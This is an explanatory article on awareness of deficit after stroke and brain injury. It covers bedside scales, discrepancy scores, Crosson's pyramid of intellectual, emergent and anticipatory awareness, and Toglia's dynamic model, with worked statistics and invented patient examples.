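# Levels and Kinds of Awareness of Deficit after Brain Injury, and Their Use in Describing AI Self-Knowledge

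## Awareness of deficit and how it is measured

Anosognosia is the lack or reduction of awareness of one's own neurological deficit. It can follow a stroke, head injury or brain tumour, and also occurs in dementia. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word, from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease", in *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914). He had seen patients with hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, who "seem unaware of or ignore the existence of their paralysis", as translated in Pia and Berti's *Anosognosia* (2015). Other doctors had already described people who did not know they were blind, and Babinski saw that the word could cover them too, as Gainotti points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026). Babinski left open whether his own patients truly did not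 know of their paralysis or were in some way refusing to know.

Two invented patients illustrate how awareness of deficit can vary. One is a retired teacher who had a stroke in the right half of her brain three days ago and cannot move her left arm or leg. She tells the doctor that she is in hospital because she felt unwell, and that her left arm is fine. When he asks her to touch his hand with it, she lies still, then says that she has done so. The other is an electrician of 34 who injured his brain in a car crash eleven months ago. He tells anyone who asks that his memory has been bad since the accident. But he plans to return to his old job next month, full time and without notes or a colleague to check his work, and he cannot see why his wife is worried. He recognises his deficit, as the teacher does not, but misjudges how it will affect his work.

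Stroke researchers have mostly studied people like the teacher, whose condition they call anosognosia for hemiplegia. They see these patients within days or weeks of the stroke and can easily check the deficit, because anyone can see that the arm does not move. Researchers who study traumatic brain injury more often use the term "impaired self-awareness". *Self-Awareness in Survivors of an Acquired Brain Injury* (Barcenas, Klonoff and colleagues, 2026) describes self-awareness as understanding one's strengths and difficulties after the injury and what they mean for daily life. In this research, the deficits are in memory, planning or temper, and the patient may be years past the injury. Researchers cannot see these deficits just by looking at the patient, so they have to rely on a test result or somebody else's opinion.

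Researchers who study brain trauma also try to distinguish impaired self-awareness from denial, which is a defence against distress. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020) describes the clinical signs of each. Patients with impaired self-awareness look blank or puzzled when they hear about their deficits, while patients in denial argue, get angry or try to end the discussion. Both groups may answer a questionnaire the same way.

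### Interviews at the bedside

The standard tool for hemiplegia is a four-point scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. The examiner moves from general questions to pointed ones and notes how far he has to go before the patient acknowledges the paralysis:

- **0**: the patient reports it spontaneously or in answer to a general question about how they are.
- **1**: the patient reports it only in answer to a specific question about the strength of the limbs.
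- **2**: the patient acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, for example by asking for a movement that then fails.
- **3**: the examiner can obtain no acknowledgement at all.

A score of 1 is hard to interpret. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, note that a fully aware patient may not mention the paralysis because they are preoccupied with something else, such as pain. Many researchers therefore count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia. The study *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* compared patients who scored 2 or more with patients who scored 0, and neither group included anyone who scored 1.

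Berti and colleagues introduced a more structured interview in 1996. The examiner asks where the patient is, why they are in hospital, how their left arm is and whether they can move it. If the patient denies any problem, the examiner asks them to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand, and then asks whether they have done it. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, scored the answers from 0 to 2. A patient who acknowledges the deficit gets 0, one who denies it but admits that their hand did not reach the examiner's gets 1, and one who denies both the deficit and the failure to reach gets 2. They classed patients who scored 1 or 2 as anosognosic.

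These two scales are similar, but they can give the same person different scores. Some patients, when the arm fails to move, say that they are too tired. Such a patient admits the failure and would get the middle score on Berti's scale, but presumably the worst score on Bisiach's, since she has never acknowledged a paralysis. Both interviews also become less reliable with repeated use because patients may learn the expected answers, as Beccherle and colleagues warn.

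Both also depend on speech, which is a problem because left-hemisphere strokes often impair language. The Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M) avoids much of this problem by using drawings of everyday actions that need both hands or both feet. The patient and a caregiver each rate how much difficulty the patient would have with each action, and the examiner calculates the difference between their ratings.

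### Ratings, and a worked discrepancy score

That difference is a discrepancy score, and it is the most common measure in the trauma literature. The Patient Competency Rating Scale (PCRS) has 30 items on things like daily chores, remembering, controlling one's temper and getting on with people. The patient rates each from 1 ("can't do") to 5 ("can do with ease"), so totals run from 30 to 150, and a relative does the same for the patient. Suppose the electrician's ratings add up to 122 and his wife's to 98:

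discrepancy = self-rating − relative's rating = 122 − 98 = +24

He rates himself 24 points higher than his wife does. Early work with the scale treated a gap of 9 or 10 points as a sign of clinically significant impairment, and later work has raised the threshold to 20. His gap exceeds both thresholds. If his wife had rated him at 108, the gap would be +14, and he would have impaired self-awareness by the older threshold but not by the newer one.

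The order of subtraction depends on how the questionnaire is scored. High scores on the Mayo-Portland Adaptability Inventory mean worse functioning, so Barcenas and colleagues subtracted the patient's rating from the relative's to make a positive number indicate poor awareness. On the PCRS, patients who rate themselves lower than their relatives rate them tend to be more depressed than those who rate themselves higher, so a negative result isn't simply a sign of extra awareness.

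A discrepancy score compares two people's ratings, and either person can be wrong. Barcenas and colleagues found that larger discrepancies were associated with heavier caregiver burden among 59 pairs of patients and caregivers (the model, which also included time since injury, explained 13% of the variance in burden). But the same caregivers completed the burden questionnaire and provided one of the two ratings in the discrepancy score. An exhausted caregiver may well rate the patient more harshly, and that alone would produce some of the association.

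Clinicians can also rate awareness themselves after a structured interview. The best known is the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview, which Fleming and colleagues published in 1996. The clinician separately rates the patient's awareness of the impairments, awareness of their practical effects, and ability to set realistic goals, each from 0 (good) to 3 (poor). The electrician would do well on the first and badly on the other two. Less often, researchers compare a patient's estimate of his own ability with his test score, or watch him do a task and count the errors he doesn't notice.

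### How common it is

Beccherle and colleagues report that published rates of anosognosia for hemiplegia after right-hemisphere stroke range from about 15% to 54%. In *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited*, Baier and Karnath (2004) suspected that differing diagnostic criteria caused much of this spread. The best illustration is *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, in which Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) gave several measures to the same patients with right-hemisphere strokes, testing 50 about three days after the stroke and 44 at about a week. Their "modified Feinberg scale" is a longer questionnaire about the arm and the illness. In the last two rows, the patients rated how well they could do things like clapping or opening a bottle.

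| Who counts as unaware | 3 days | 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach score of 1 or more | 50% | 43% |
| Bisiach score of 2 or more | 32% | 18% |
| Bisiach score of 3 | 18% | 7% |
| Modified Feinberg score above 0 | 44% | 38% |
| Overrates own movement before trying it | 69% | 52% |
| Overrates own movement just after trying it | 54% | 53% |

So the rate for one group of patients in one week can be 18% or 69%, depending on the question and the cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 2, the rate also fell over time, from 32% to 18% within a week and to 5% at six months. These changes are only rough estimates, because the 5% is one patient out of 19 and only 14 people took part in all three sessions.

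The side of the stroke matters too, though perhaps less than people used to think. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012) reports that among 566 consecutive patients in the Copenhagen Stroke Study, 36% of those with right-hemisphere strokes had anosognosia, compared with 9% of those with left-hemisphere strokes. In a sample of 33 left-hemisphere patients, 40% showed signs of it on the picture-based VATA-M. The sample is small, but the result fits the suspicion that verbal interviews miss anosognosia in people with damaged language.

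Estimates for brain trauma also vary. In *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) report impaired self-awareness in 30–50% of patients with moderate to severe trauma, and at least some impairment in 76–97% of patients in the early post-acute phase, roughly the first year. On the PCRS, a Spanish study with a threshold of 5 points found that 40% of patients overrated themselves, and a later one with a threshold of 20 points found 20%. Rates can differ between measures even within one sample. Of the 80 outpatients Ownsworth and colleagues assessed, 12% fell in the worst category on Fleming's interview and 26% on the Awareness Questionnaire, another self–other rating form.

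Recovery is slower than after a stroke. In a 17-year study cited by Barcenas and colleagues, self-awareness improved over the first two years after the injury and had levelled off by five years.

### Degrees or dimensions

Some of this variation depends only on where the cut-off is set. The first three rows of the table come from one scale, and moving the cut-off from 1 to 3 is like changing the height at which a person counts as tall. It is less clear that the last two rows differ from the first three only in this way, and they may measure something else.

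Graded and multidimensional models of awareness of deficit are easy to confuse. In a graded model, awareness varies in degree along a single scale. In a multidimensional model, it varies along several scales, and one person can be high on one and low on another. Both models imply that awareness is not all-or-none, so evidence for that claim does not favour either one.

A single total score cannot tell the two apart. Take the electrician's +24 and set beside him two more invented patients with the same total:

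| Gap between self-rating and relative's rating | Memory | Everyday tasks | Temper and dealings with people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | +2 | +16 | +6 | +24 |
| Second patient | +18 | +4 | +2 | +24 |
| Third patient | +8 | +8 | +8 | +24 |

On a graded model, these three patients are equally unaware, and the columns differ because of measurement error or because some items are easier to judge than others. On a multidimensional model, the patients have quite different problems. The totals are consistent with both models, and would be even with ten thousand patients, because a single score per person can always be ranked from low to high.

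Bisiach's scale records the first point at which the patient acknowledges the paralysis, on the assumption that everything beyond that point is in order. Azouvi and Peskine recall the neurologist Gabriel Anton's nineteenth-century observation that a patient may admit to hemiplegia but still set about walking or knitting, and such a patient scores 0 on this scale.

To separate the models, researchers need at least two scores for each person. If one quantity lies behind both, people should come out in much the same order on both. They will not do so perfectly, since no test is free of error. By a standard result in the theory of testing, the correlation that one can expect to observe is

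r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of a test's variance that is not error. Two tests of exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.7, would correlate at only 0.7. A moderate correlation is therefore an invitation to look further and no proof of separate dimensions.

Sherer and colleagues found similar correlations in 2003 when they compared two questionnaires used after traumatic brain injury, the PCRS and the Awareness Questionnaire. Patients' self-ratings on the two forms correlated at 0.50, which means they shared a quarter of their variance. Much of the shortfall must come from differences between the forms rather than from different kinds of self-awareness, which can't explain why family members' ratings of the patients correlated at only 0.62 and clinicians' at 0.69. The PCRS asks what the patient can do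 now, while the Awareness Questionnaire asks how that compares with before the injury.

Vocat and colleagues' stroke data are more informative because the correlations vary so much. The Bisiach and modified Feinberg scales correlated at 0.82 at three days and 0.76 at a week, and patients' ratings of their own movements correlated with those scales at about 0.60 to 0.76. These measures could all reflect one quantity, measured with some error. But the same patients' estimates of how many words they could produce in a minute showed almost no link with awareness of paralysis, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.17. Vocat and colleagues also report no significant link between awareness of paralysis and awareness of spatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. This is weaker evidence, since the correlations were 0.34 and 0.57 and the second came from very few patients.

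The strongest evidence against a single scale of awareness is that patients can be aware of either of two deficits but not the other. A single scale could explain why some patients know about their blindness but not their paralysis, if paralysis is harder to notice, but it could not also explain why other patients show the reverse. In 2004, Marcel and colleagues found dissociations in both directions between unawareness of paralysis, of lost sensation and of lost vision. Azouvi's group found only weak correlations between unawareness of paralysis, of visual loss and of neglect in 206 patients.

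So awareness divides by deficit: a person can know about one and not another. This does not show that awareness of a single deficit divides further, whether into knowing of it, noticing it and foreseeing it, or into what a patient says and what his behaviour implies. One hint that it may comes from the Motor Unawareness Assessment, a recent 40-item battery given to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into five components, two of which were explicit and implicit awareness of the same paralysis. The other three concern ownership of the limb, illusory movement and emotion, and a battery with items on those topics will tend to produce components for them.

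## Intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness

The best-known classification of awareness of a single deficit comes from rehabilitation after head injury. Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989), in *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, distinguished three kinds of awareness that a brain injury can damage. Intellectual awareness is being able to say that a function is impaired and what the consequences are. Emergent awareness is recognising a difficulty while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing that a deficit will cause difficulty in a coming task. They drew the three as a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base and anticipatory awareness at the top.

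They wanted to work out which patients could use which ways of compensating for a deficit. *Impaired self-awareness following acquired brain injury* (Murphy, 2005) points out that the pyramid is a way to classify patients and is not meant to explain what has gone wrong in the brain.

The classification applies to one deficit at a time. A patient may have anticipatory awareness of a weak leg but only emergent awareness of poor memory. Murphy cites a 1987 study by Tyerman in which people became aware of their physical problems before their other problems.

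### One shopping trip at each level

Suppose the electrician's wife asks him to buy eight things for dinner. His memory is equally bad in all four versions of the trip below, and only his awareness of the problem differs.

With no awareness, he says his memory is fine and leaves without a list. He comes home with five of the eight things. When his wife asks about the other three, he says she never mentioned them.

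If he has only intellectual awareness, he correctly tells her that his memory has been bad since the crash. But he still leaves without a list, because it does not occur to him that he will need his memory at the shop. He pays for five things without noticing that anything is missing, and finds out when his wife unpacks the bag.

If he also has emergent awareness, he again leaves without a list, but in the second aisle he realises he has forgotten what he came for. He can phone home and ask.

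With all three kinds of awareness, the electrician thinks about his shopping trip before he goes. Bandiera, Villalobos and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability*, break anticipatory awareness into three parts: expecting a deficit to cause a problem, realising which problem it will cause, and realising beforehand that a given compensation would make that problem less likely. The electrician expects his poor memory to cause trouble, expects to come home without half the shopping, and sees that a written list would help. He could presumably have some of these parts without the others, for example if he expected trouble but didn't know what to do about it.

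Intellectual awareness has grades too. In Murphy's account of the pyramid, a patient with the basic grade understands to some extent that a function is impaired, and a patient with a more advanced grade also understands the implications. Synovec and Berry (2017) add, in *Adapting Together*, a guide for clinicians who treat homeless people with brain injuries, that it takes more intellectual awareness to recognize what the activities that cause trouble have in common. The electrician as first described, who admits to a bad memory but plans to work full time without notes, has only the basic grade.

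### The prerequisite claim

The pyramid also carries a claim about which kinds of awareness can occur without the others. As Sigala and colleagues put it, intellectual awareness is a prerequisite for emergent awareness, and anticipatory awareness requires both. With I, E and A for the three kinds, and an arrow for "only if", the claim is:

E → I

A → (I and E)

Each of the three kinds of awareness can be present or absent, so there are eight possible profiles. The first rule excludes the two profiles with emergent but not intellectual awareness. The second excludes two more, which leaves four.

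| Intellectual | Emergent | Anticipatory | Allowed? | The electrician and his shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | Says his memory is fine, and neither expects nor notices any forgetting |
| yes | no | no | yes | Says his memory is bad, but neither expects nor notices any forgetting on this trip |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Says his memory is bad and notices in the shop that he has lost track |
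| yes | yes | yes | yes | Says his memory is bad, expects to forget things and notices when he does |
| no | yes | no | **no** | Says his memory is fine, but notices in the shop that he has lost track |
| no | no | yes | **no** | Says his memory is fine and never notices a lapse, but expects to come home without things |
| no | yes | yes | **no** | Says his memory is fine, but expects to forget things and notices when he does |
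| yes | no | yes | **no** | Says his memory is bad and expects to forget things, but does not notice when he does |

Murphy also takes the pyramid to describe the order of recovery. If that is right, a patient who recovers awareness should go through the first four rows from top to bottom.

Some of the excluded profiles are much stranger than others. It is hard to picture a man who expects to forget things but denies any memory problem and never notices a lapse. The man in the last row is more familiar. His wife tells him every evening what he has forgotten, and over some months he learns to expect lapses without ever having noticed one himself. *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale*, which presents the three levels according to its own interpretation of Crosson's pyramid, attributes intellectual awareness mostly to feedback from relatives or clinicians.

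The same feedback could also teach a patient to expect problems. His foresight would then depend on what other people had noticed rather than on what he had noticed himself.

Whether emergent awareness requires intellectual awareness depends on what "recognising a problem" means. Synovec and Berry reason that a person has to recognise that a problem exists before he can realise that it is occurring. If the electrician has to recognise his lapse as a case of his memory deficit, he must already know about the deficit, and the requirement is true by definition. But if he only has to notice that something is going wrong, he could stand puzzled in the aisle, as healthy people often do, without knowing that his memory is impaired. The requirement is then an empirical claim and may be false, because people can find out that they have a deficit by noticing their own mistakes, in which case emergent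 awareness would come first.

Another difficulty is that intellectual awareness comes in grades, while the table allows only "yes" or "no". The electrician gets a "yes" if he only has to say that his memory is bad, but a "no" if he must also grasp what follows from it. If he then notices a lapse in the shop, he fits the hierarchy under the lenient standard but is a counterexample under the strict one, because he has emergent awareness without intellectual awareness. Anyone testing the hierarchy therefore has to fix the standard beforehand. Toglia and Kirk later proposed a model without the hierarchy.

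### Four kinds of compensation

Crosson and colleagues sorted patients' ways of compensating for a deficit into four types by what triggers them. The trigger largely determines the awareness each type needs.

| Compensation | Trigger | Awareness needed | The electrician and his shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | The patient foresees a problem | All three kinds | Writes a list because he expects to forget some of the eight things |
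| Recognition | The patient notices a problem as it happens | Intellectual and emergent | Realises that he has lost track and phones his wife |
| Situational | A familiar type of situation | Intellectual | Writes a list before every trip, because his therapist taught him to |
| External | Another person, or something in the surroundings | None | Takes the list that his wife puts in his hand |

A shopping list alone is therefore poor evidence of awareness. The electrician may be carrying one because he foresaw a problem, because he always does or because his wife gave it to him.

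A patient who uses a situational compensation does not have to judge each time whether he will need help. But he has to accept that his memory is bad enough to make the habit worth keeping, or he will probably drop it. The habit is also rigid. He writes a shopping list even when he needs only a pint of milk, and the habit does not help in situations outside his training.

External compensation requires the least awareness from the patient. Synovec and Berry give the example of a phone call the day before an appointment, which can help patients at any level of awareness. Checking a calendar at the same time every day requires more awareness, because patients have to see the need for it and start it themselves.

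Some patients may always depend on external help. According to Murphy, Crosson's group thought that people with severe deficits in memory or abstract reasoning might never reach the highest grade of intellectual awareness. This is plausible, since someone who forgets each lapse cannot notice a pattern, and someone who cannot reason abstractly will struggle to see what the lapses have in common. The group also saw denial as a barrier that can keep patients from acquiring intellectual awareness and weaken their motivation to use a strategy.

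### Matching treatment to the level

A therapist who uses this scheme first finds out what level of awareness a patient has reached for a particular deficit. She can then teach a compensation that he can already use, or try to raise his awareness so that he can use a more flexible one. The electrician could sensibly start by routinely writing down every job, whether or not he thinks he needs to. *Informational Practices of Postacute Brain Injury Patients During Personal Recovery* gives the more ambitious aim of improving emergent and anticipatory awareness so that patients can compensate when they notice or foresee a problem.

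How to raise awareness also depends on the level. Sigala and colleagues suggest feedback during the task for patients who know about their deficit but do not notice its effects, and more basic work on the knowledge itself for patients with a more general lack of awareness. Psychiatric Times' *Changes in Self-Awareness Following Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes several techniques. In one, the patient predicts how much help he will need with a task, does it, and compares the result with his prediction. In another, he and the therapist watch a video of his performance and pause it to discuss the errors, which can improve intellectual and emergent awareness. In a third, called "guided failure", the therapist lets him struggle without cues so that he discovers his errors himself. This is particularly useful for emergent and anticipatory awareness, but the therapist has to choose the task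 carefully, because failing at a job is harder to bear than failing to cook a meal.

Greater awareness of deficits may cause distress. Bandiera and colleagues found that 17 patients with low intellectual awareness reported less anxiety and depression than 43 patients with higher awareness. But the study compared different people at one point in time, so it does not show that gaining awareness made anyone more anxious or depressed.

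Attempts to raise awareness can also fail. Murphy tried individual programmes with two patients, and neither was effective. Murphy also describes a 1998 study in which Sohlberg and colleagues trained two people, some time after their injuries, to use strategies. The training reduced interrupting and increased independence in grocery shopping, but awareness did not increase.

Murphy considers this preliminary evidence that people can compensate without intellectual awareness, which the pyramid cannot explain. Whether the pyramid can explain it depends on what triggered the strategies. If other people or objects prompted them, they were external compensations, which Crosson's scheme already allows for. If the two people started them unprompted, out of habit, then situational compensation needs less awareness than the scheme assumes. Either way, the study suggests that a therapist can teach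 a strategy without waiting for awareness.

### Other uses of the same words

Later authors have kept Crosson's three terms but changed what they refer to. A stroke patient may say that her left arm is fine, then try to lift it at the doctor's request and admit that it will not move. She would score 2 on Bisiach's scale. Beccherle and colleagues call this emergent awareness, meaning awareness that appears only when the patient has to perform an action. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* uses the term in the same way and points out the safety risks. Such a patient may discover that her leg is paralysed by getting out of bed.

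In the pyramid model, emergent awareness requires earlier knowledge of the deficit. This patient had, or at least expressed, no such knowledge a moment before. If she again says her arm is fine ten minutes later, she closely resembles the case in the fifth row of the table, which the model's prerequisite claim rules out.

Beccherle and colleagues also use "intellectual awareness" more loosely, for patients who recognise in a general way that they have had a stroke and may have deficits, but who still insist that they can move even after they fail. By Crosson's definition, these patients lack intellectual awareness of their paralysis, because they do not accept that they have it.

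Gainotti turns the three levels into grades of severity of anosognosia. At the intellectual level, the most severe, patients cannot understand that they have the disability. At the emergent level, they are unaware at first but can recognise the disability when it causes a problem. At the anticipatory level, the mildest, they are not fully aware but can foresee difficulties and see that compensations would help. The labels are confusing because "intellectual" refers to awareness the patient lacks, while "emergent" and "anticipatory" refer to awareness the patient still has. A patient at Gainotti's emergent level can notice problems as they happen, whereas a patient with what Crosson and colleagues call an emergent awareness deficit cannot.

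Researchers disagree about what a discrepancy score measures. Bandiera and colleagues treat it as measuring intellectual awareness, at the bottom of the pyramid. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* assigns the same kind of score to anticipatory awareness, at the top, on the grounds that patients have to judge their deficits and place that knowledge in a timeframe. Two studies of "anticipatory awareness" may therefore have used different measures, one a questionnaire and the other a prediction about a task.

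From here on, the three terms have the meanings given at the start of this section, and a discrepancy score from a general questionnaire counts as a measure of intellectual awareness. "Emergent awareness" covers any recognition of a difficulty while it is happening, whether or not the person already knew about the deficit. This definition allows the prerequisite claim to be tested, whereas requiring prior knowledge would make the claim true by definition.

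### A test built on the levels

Few instruments measure the upper levels of awareness. Mahoney, Alvarado and Mendonca (2025), in *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test*, cite a review of nine awareness assessments. Seven covered only basic knowledge of a deficit, one covered intellectual and emergent awareness, and one covered emergent and anticipatory awareness. Their own test is meant to cover all three levels.

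The test takes 30 to 45 minutes and has two tasks. In the first, the therapist collects ten objects from the patient's surroundings, and the patient chooses four and puts them away where they belong. In the second, the patient organises three medicines for the week, following the prescriptions on the bottles. The first task depends more on movement and the second more on thinking, so the therapist can compare the patient's awareness of physical and cognitive deficits. The patient answers questions about how difficult the task will be, which parts will cause trouble and how it is going. The therapist also observes the patient and rates their awareness.

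Mahoney and colleagues checked whether different therapists would give the same scores. They filmed three people with acquired brain injury taking the test, and ten occupational therapists scored the videos separately. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.971, 0.993 and 0.960 for the three people.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because they describe the average score of ten therapists, and a patient in a clinic normally has one. A standard formula converts the reliability of an average of k raters into that of a single rater:

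r(single) = r(average) / [k − (k − 1) × r(average)]

With k = 10, the lowest figure becomes 0.960 / (10 − 8.64) = 0.71, and the other two become 0.77 and 0.93. Agreement was also highest on the items where patients rated themselves from 1 to 5, which left the therapists little to judge, and only moderate when therapists had to assess emergent awareness themselves. Each figure concerns one patient, so it measures how similarly the therapists scored that patient's items, not whether the test can tell a more aware patient from a less aware one.

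The questions may also produce some of the awareness they are meant to measure. A patient who foresees trouble when a therapist asks about it might never think of it when alone with the pill bottles.

To enter the study, all three people had to say that they had a brain injury and name some of its effects. Mahoney and colleagues recommend this condition for anyone taking the test, because they think people must acknowledge a problem before they can anticipate its consequences. Used this way, the test assumes that part of the pyramid is correct, so it cannot identify a patient who denies a deficit but still foresees the difficulties it causes.

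## Whether the levels form a hierarchy

The Dynamic Comprehensive Model of Awareness, the main alternative to the pyramid, has the same three kinds of awareness but no fixed order among them. Toglia and Kirk (2000) proposed it in *Understanding awareness deficits following brain injury*, arguing that a hierarchy misses much of the complexity in how patients behave. In their model, beliefs, tasks and circumstances all affect one another.

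### Stored knowledge and online awareness

The model separates what people know about themselves before a task from what they become aware of while doing it. Metacognitive knowledge consists of stored beliefs about one's abilities and about tasks. In Cho's summary of the model, it includes knowledge of how tasks and strategies work and of one's own strengths and limits. Online awareness is judgement of one's performance on a particular task, just before, during or just after it.

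The electrician's shopping trip involves both. Before he leaves, he sizes up the task, which is to buy eight things from a shop he knows, with plenty of time. He draws on his stored belief about his memory and expects to come home with everything. In the shop he keeps track, well or badly, of how he is doing. At home he looks at the five things he has bought, three fewer than he expected, and judges how the trip went.

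This mismatch may change what he does next, so that he goes back with a list. If it happens often enough, it may also change what he believes about his memory. *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness* (Toglia and Goverover, 2022) describes stored beliefs as fairly stable and slow to change, while online awareness varies with the task, the person's mood and how much the task matters to him. One bad trip should therefore do little to change the electrician's beliefs, because he has years of successful shopping behind him and can blame the noise in the shop. After ten bad trips, that explanation is much less convincing.

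Some patients do not learn even then. According to Sigala and colleagues, people with acquired brain injury may regulate their performance accurately in the moment but return to their old beliefs about it afterwards. Beliefs also influence online awareness. A man who is sure of his memory will probably judge the trip to be easy and see no reason to check his basket.

The model also gives a reason to expect awareness to vary between tasks. Toglia and Kirk thought that familiar tasks make it easier to recognise errors, because the person can compare the present attempt with earlier ones. The electrician knows how wiring a socket should go, but if his therapist gives him an unfamiliar puzzle, he has no earlier attempts to compare it with and may do badly without realising it.

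The two models correspond roughly as follows:

| Level in the pyramid | Part of the dynamic model | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual awareness | Metacognitive knowledge | Away from any task |
| Anticipatory awareness | Online awareness: sizing up the task | Just before the task |
| Emergent awareness | Online awareness: noticing errors | During the task |
| No equivalent | Online awareness: judging how it went | Just after the task |

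Anticipatory awareness is the hardest to classify. If a therapist asks the electrician how many things he will remember, he must rely mostly on what he already believes about his memory. Toglia and Goverover concede that people may use stored knowledge to make such predictions, but most of the studies they reviewed treat predictions as online awareness. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* instead equates anticipatory awareness with metacognitive knowledge.

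Toglia and Kirk's dynamic model is also harder to refute, because it allows all eight of the profiles in the previous section, whereas the pyramid allows only four. Patients who have one kind of awareness without another are therefore weak evidence for the dynamic model. Better evidence would come from testing its more specific claims, such as that online awareness varies more between tasks than stored knowledge does, and responds sooner to treatment.

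### O'Keeffe's three correlations

Researchers often cite one study as evidence that the parts separate. O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2007), in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, tested 31 patients and 31 healthy controls on three components of awareness:

- **Metacognitive knowledge**: an interview about the person's difficulties, and the gap between self-ratings and another person's ratings on questionnaires.
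- **Emergent awareness**: how well people noticed their own errors during tests of sustained attention.
- **Anticipatory awareness**: how well people predicted their own performance on two cognitive tests.

The table gives the correlations between these components, with rough 95% confidence intervals for a sample of 31 patients.

| Pair | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and emergent awareness | 0.184 | −0.18 to 0.51 |
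| Knowledge and anticipatory awareness | 0.009 | −0.35 to 0.36 |
| Emergent and anticipatory awareness | 0.717 | 0.49 to 0.85 |

The intervals come from a standard method, which converts each correlation r to a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √28 = 0.19

For the first pair, z is 0.186. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.18 and 0.56, which convert back to correlations of −0.18 and 0.51.

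Emergent and anticipatory awareness were clearly correlated in this study (0.717), and more strongly than emergent awareness was with knowledge (0.184). A standard test of the difference, allowing for both correlations coming from the same people, gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The link between knowledge and emergent awareness is much less certain. The interval runs from a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one. Imperfect tests could also make its upper end too low. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.51 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.51 / 0.7 = 0.73. The study did not find a link between what patients know about their deficits and what they notice, but its results do not rule out a substantial one.

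The choice of instruments may also explain part of the pattern. Emergent and anticipatory awareness were both measured with laboratory tests, so fatigue, poor concentration or anything else that affects how a person approaches such tests could affect both scores. Knowledge was measured with an interview and questionnaires, and its score depended partly on another person's opinion. Scores obtained in similar ways tend to correlate more strongly than scores obtained in different ways, even when they all reflect the same ability.

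### What a prerequisite predicts

If the pyramid is right, intellectual awareness is a prerequisite for emergent awareness, so no patient should have emergent awareness without intellectual awareness. This does not definitely imply any particular size of correlation, so even a precisely estimated correlation of zero would not test the pyramid directly.

Driving licences work in the same way. Suppose a country grants bus licences only to people who already have a car licence. Nearly every adult there has a car licence and very few have a bus licence, so knowing that someone has a car licence barely helps you predict whether they have a bus licence. The correlation between the two licences is close to zero, even though everyone with a bus licence also has a car licence.

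Here are two invented clinics, each with 31 patients:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Says his memory is bad, and notices lapses | 4 | 14 |
| Says his memory is bad, but does not notice lapses | 25 | 2 |
| Says his memory is fine, but notices lapses | **0** | **2** |
| Says his memory is fine, and does not notice lapses | 2 | 13 |
| Correlation | 0.10 | 0.74 |

Clinic A fits the pyramid perfectly despite a very low correlation, while Clinic B has a high correlation but includes two patients whom the pyramid excludes. Judging the pyramid by the correlations would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion in both clinics.

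The same is true of graded scores. Suppose that patients' knowledge sets an upper limit on how much they notice. On a graph with knowledge along the bottom and emergent awareness up the side, patients would fall in the triangle below the diagonal. If they were spread evenly over that triangle, the correlation would be 0.5. With tests whose reliability is 0.7, it would fall to about 0.35, well inside O'Keeffe's interval. It would fall further if most patients had good knowledge of their deficits, because they would cluster on the right of the graph.

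A correlation also cannot show whether noticing requires knowledge or knowledge requires noticing. Only the pattern of empty cells can distinguish these claims.

A low correlation still matters. If half of O'Keeffe's patients had intellectual awareness, half had emergent awareness and the two were truly unrelated, about a quarter of the patients, or eight people, would notice their errors without knowing about their deficits. That many exceptions would be a serious problem for the pyramid. But the three correlations can't show whether there were such patients, because that depends on individual scores.

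### Results on both sides

Abreu, Seale and colleagues (2001) tested the hierarchy directly in an earlier study, *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury*. They compared 55 people with acquired brain injury in a residential rehabilitation centre with ten people without brain injury, rating intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness for dressing, planning a meal and managing money. Patients rated their own abilities higher than clinicians did, and the analysis gave no statistical support for a hierarchy.

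Abreu and colleagues did not find a hierarchy, but their result doesn't show that none exists. They limited their conclusion to the levels "as defined and measured" in their study and called for better definitions. Their study has one clear advantage over O'Keeffe's because it assessed all three levels on the same everyday activities.

Toglia and Goverover reviewed the research since then. They searched for work that used the dynamic model and included 54 studies. Thirteen measured both general awareness (their other name for metacognitive knowledge) and online awareness. Only three assessed online awareness before, during and after a task.

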